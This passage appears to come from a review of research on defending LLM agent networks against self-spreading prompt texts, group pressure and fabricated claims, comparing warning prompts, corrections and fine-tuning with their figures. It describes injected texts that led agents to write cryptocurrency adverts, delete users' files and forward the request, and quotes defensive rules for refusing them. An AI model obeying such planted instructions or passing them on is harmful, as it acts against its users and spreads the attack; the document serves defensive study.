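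The paper's simulations are weaker evidence, because the researchers assumed how beliefs change and then calculated what the firewall would do. Further experiments cover how agents weigh evidence, how sources depend on each other and how beliefs are revised over several rounds. Other claims rest on argument, including the claim that an agent trained to spot manipulation in a card game could use the same defence in a political debate without retraining. The researchers also concede that an extra layer can accumulate its own errors, and that a system which records how easily a user's beliefs shift would threaten that user's privacy.

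A much simpler way to track provenance is to instruct agents, as described earlier, to record in each saved note who made the claim and any doubt about it. Provenance would also make deletion more reliable by helping to identify new or rewritten entries based on the original line, which remain if only that line is deleted.

### Warning the agent

The most successful warning was a single paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the standing instructions of agents in their chain experiment. It told the agents that some others carried ideas designed to spread themselves, and that they should refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. The researchers tested the warning against texts that called for a specific action, such as writing a cryptocurrency advertisement or deleting a user's files. These texts had spread well among unwarned agents,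 but the warning stopped them almost completely. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its own instructions.

The researchers then reran their automated search against warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, looking for texts that would spread despite the warning. They gave the search program the full conversations so that it could work out why each attempt had failed. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one new agent. The best advertisement for the cryptocurrency infected that first agent about 5% of the time. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the text on.

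Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that their texts had to include an open request to be copied, because less explicit texts stopped spreading. The warning therefore describes the one feature every successful text needed. The researchers don't rule out a cleverer attack, such as first persuading the model to ignore its standing instructions.

An ordinary false fact, such as the note about Calder, contains no instruction to copy it. If it spreads, it does so because other agents find it useful. A warning could mark it as suspicious only by naming the false claim, which the person writing the warning usually doesn't know in advance. The near-total immunity therefore applies to self-copying instructions and doesn't show how well a warning would work against false memories in general.

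The experiment measured how often agents became infected, but it did not test whether the warning also stops them from passing on legitimate messages. Many of these have the same form as the forbidden request. For example, a project manager might ask every agent to switch to a new version of a library and tell its teammates to do the same. One warned agent in the experiment apologised in case the message it had refused was a genuine systems test.

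Xu and colleagues tried two longer prompts in MANBENCH, where a group argues for a wrong answer. The cognitive anchoring prompt tells the agent to answer from its own knowledge first, treat what others say as unverified, and change its answer only for an exceptionally good argument. The source scrutiny prompt tells the agent to assume that the group may be trying to persuade it, work out each speaker's role, and treat perfect agreement as a bad sign. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave up an answer it had got right alone.

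| Group and time of test | No defence | Cognitive anchoring | Source scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic group, at once | 46.0% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Role-based group, at once | 56.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% |
| Role-based group, later | 33.6% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

The last row should carry less weight because its undefended rate comes from the condition in which MANBENCH's shift rates and error rates are inconsistent with each other. The prompts also lowered GPT-4o-mini's shift rate on medical questions. With a role-based group and an immediate test, it fell from 41.97% to 15.41% with anchoring and to 19.34% with scrutiny.

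These effects are large, but the test favours the defence. The shift rate covers only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so an instruction to trust its own knowledge leads it to the right answer. The travel assistant has no knowledge of its own about its user's provider, so with the same instruction it might distrust a true note about the provider as much as a false one, or it might ignore the instruction.

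### Correcting the claim

Yu and colleagues compared general caution with corrections aimed at a particular claim. They used six Qwen3-8B agents in a fully connected network and withdrew the fabricator at round 5 in every version. The two precautions, in place from the start, were a sentence reminding honest agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it, and a label marking the original background pages as official sources. The two corrections came after round 5. One was a single article disputing the claim, which agents could find by searching. In the other, the platform notified every honest agent that a review had found the claim false and that they should not treat or share it as established fact.

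| Measure | Reach at round 10 | Claims accepted by all five honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels on official pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

If each claim is treated as one observation, the margin of error on a difference between two rows near the top of the table is about 4 points. The reminder's effect is barely larger than that, and the labels' effect could easily be noise. The labels' small effect is not surprising, because the official pages never mentioned the invented entity, so even an agent that trusted them completely would have found nothing in them to contradict the claim.

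The corrections had a large advantage over the general reminder because they named the false claim. Identifying that claim among everything the agents might read is the hard part, and someone had already done it. Because the two corrections differed from the two precautions in both timing and content, the experiment doesn't show that correcting a belief is easier than preventing one. To separate the effects of timing and content, the researchers could send the notice before the fabricator starts and give the general reminder only after round 5.

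The notice also reached every agent, whereas agents saw the article only if it ranked among the top three search results. By then, the web could hold as many as 30 articles supporting the claim, five from the fabricator and up to 25 from honest agents that had accepted it. The notice declared the claim false, while the article was milder. Yu and colleagues had a separate model write it, with instructions to explain why the supporting post failed to establish the claim and not to treat missing evidence as proof of the opposite. An agent persuaded by such an article might reasonably move to "uncertain". It is unclear how much of the 29-point difference comes from reach and how much from wording.

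All 540 claims were false, so nobody knows how often these measures would make agents reject true ones. A defence that made agents reject everything would have scored perfectly. The notice gave no reasons, so a mistaken or forged one might remove a true belief just as effectively. Anyone who relies on such notices has to protect the channel that carries them.

### Training the model

Training can build resistance to a group into the model itself. Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 examples in which their two defensive prompts had led to a correct answer, and trained models on the reasoning in those examples. With a role-based group and an immediate test, the shift rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 18.2%.

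They then tested whether the trained model could still benefit from other agents by having the whole group argue for the correct answer. The model abandoned its own correct answer in 38.5% of cases, more often than before training. A model that had only learned to ignore the group would have kept most of those answers. This one seems to have learned to go against whatever the group said. It would therefore work badly with other agents, and an attacker could easily push it into a wrong answer by arguing for the right one.

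Adding 1,000 cooperative examples largely fixed this. In half of them the group corrected the agent's mistake, and in the other half it added useful detail to a correct answer. A model trained on both sets abandoned 21.5% of its correct answers when a role-based group was misleading and 1.1% when the group was helpful. The benefit clearly outweighed the small loss of resistance. Defences should therefore also be tested with other agents that are right, which Xu and colleagues report doing for the trained models but not for the prompts.

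The paper's abstract gives a single figure for all its defences, an average reduction of 74.40% in the Mandela effect compared with no defence. The paper doesn't explain how this average was calculated, or which models, groups and defences it includes. It is presumably a relative reduction, so a fall from 40% to about 10% would count as 74.40%. Among the results reported as numbers, the prompts reduced GPT-4o's shift rate by 42–70%, and the prompts and training together reduced the rates on medical questions by 41–63%. Of these results, only those for the trained Llama model were better than the average, with reductions of 78% and 82% from an exceptionally high starting rate. Most of the other results appear only in charts. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should expect from any one defence.

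### Has the belief gone?

A drop in acceptance after a correction is ambiguous evidence of a change in belief, as was the rise before it. The platform's notice was new, sounded official, offered no evidence and included an instruction. Agents that then rejected the claim may have concluded that it was false, or may have only followed the latest authoritative text. They may have repeated the articles at first and the notice later, without believing either.

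Without a defence, nearly all acceptance came from claims that all five honest agents accepted. After the notice, such claims accounted for only 10.9 of the 27.8 points, and the other 16.9 came from claims on which the agents disagreed. Because the agents ran on the same model and had received the same notice, their disagreement suggests that the notice and the older material had similar influence on them, more than that they had firmly concluded the claim was invented. However, differences in the agents' private notes could also have divided them.

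Compliance is enough if the platform can keep the notice in front of every agent, but not if the notice drops out of the context while the old notes and articles remain. A researcher could test this by removing only the notice after round 10 and asking again. If acceptance rose back towards 84.4%, the notice had only suppressed the answer. The recommendation task that Yu and colleagues used elsewhere would add an indirect check, since an agent might reject the claim that Sohwa joined IVE and still suggest following her.

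Researchers should also send the same notice about true claims that the model knows well. If an agent gives those up as readily as false ones, it is following the notice, even if it gives other reasons.
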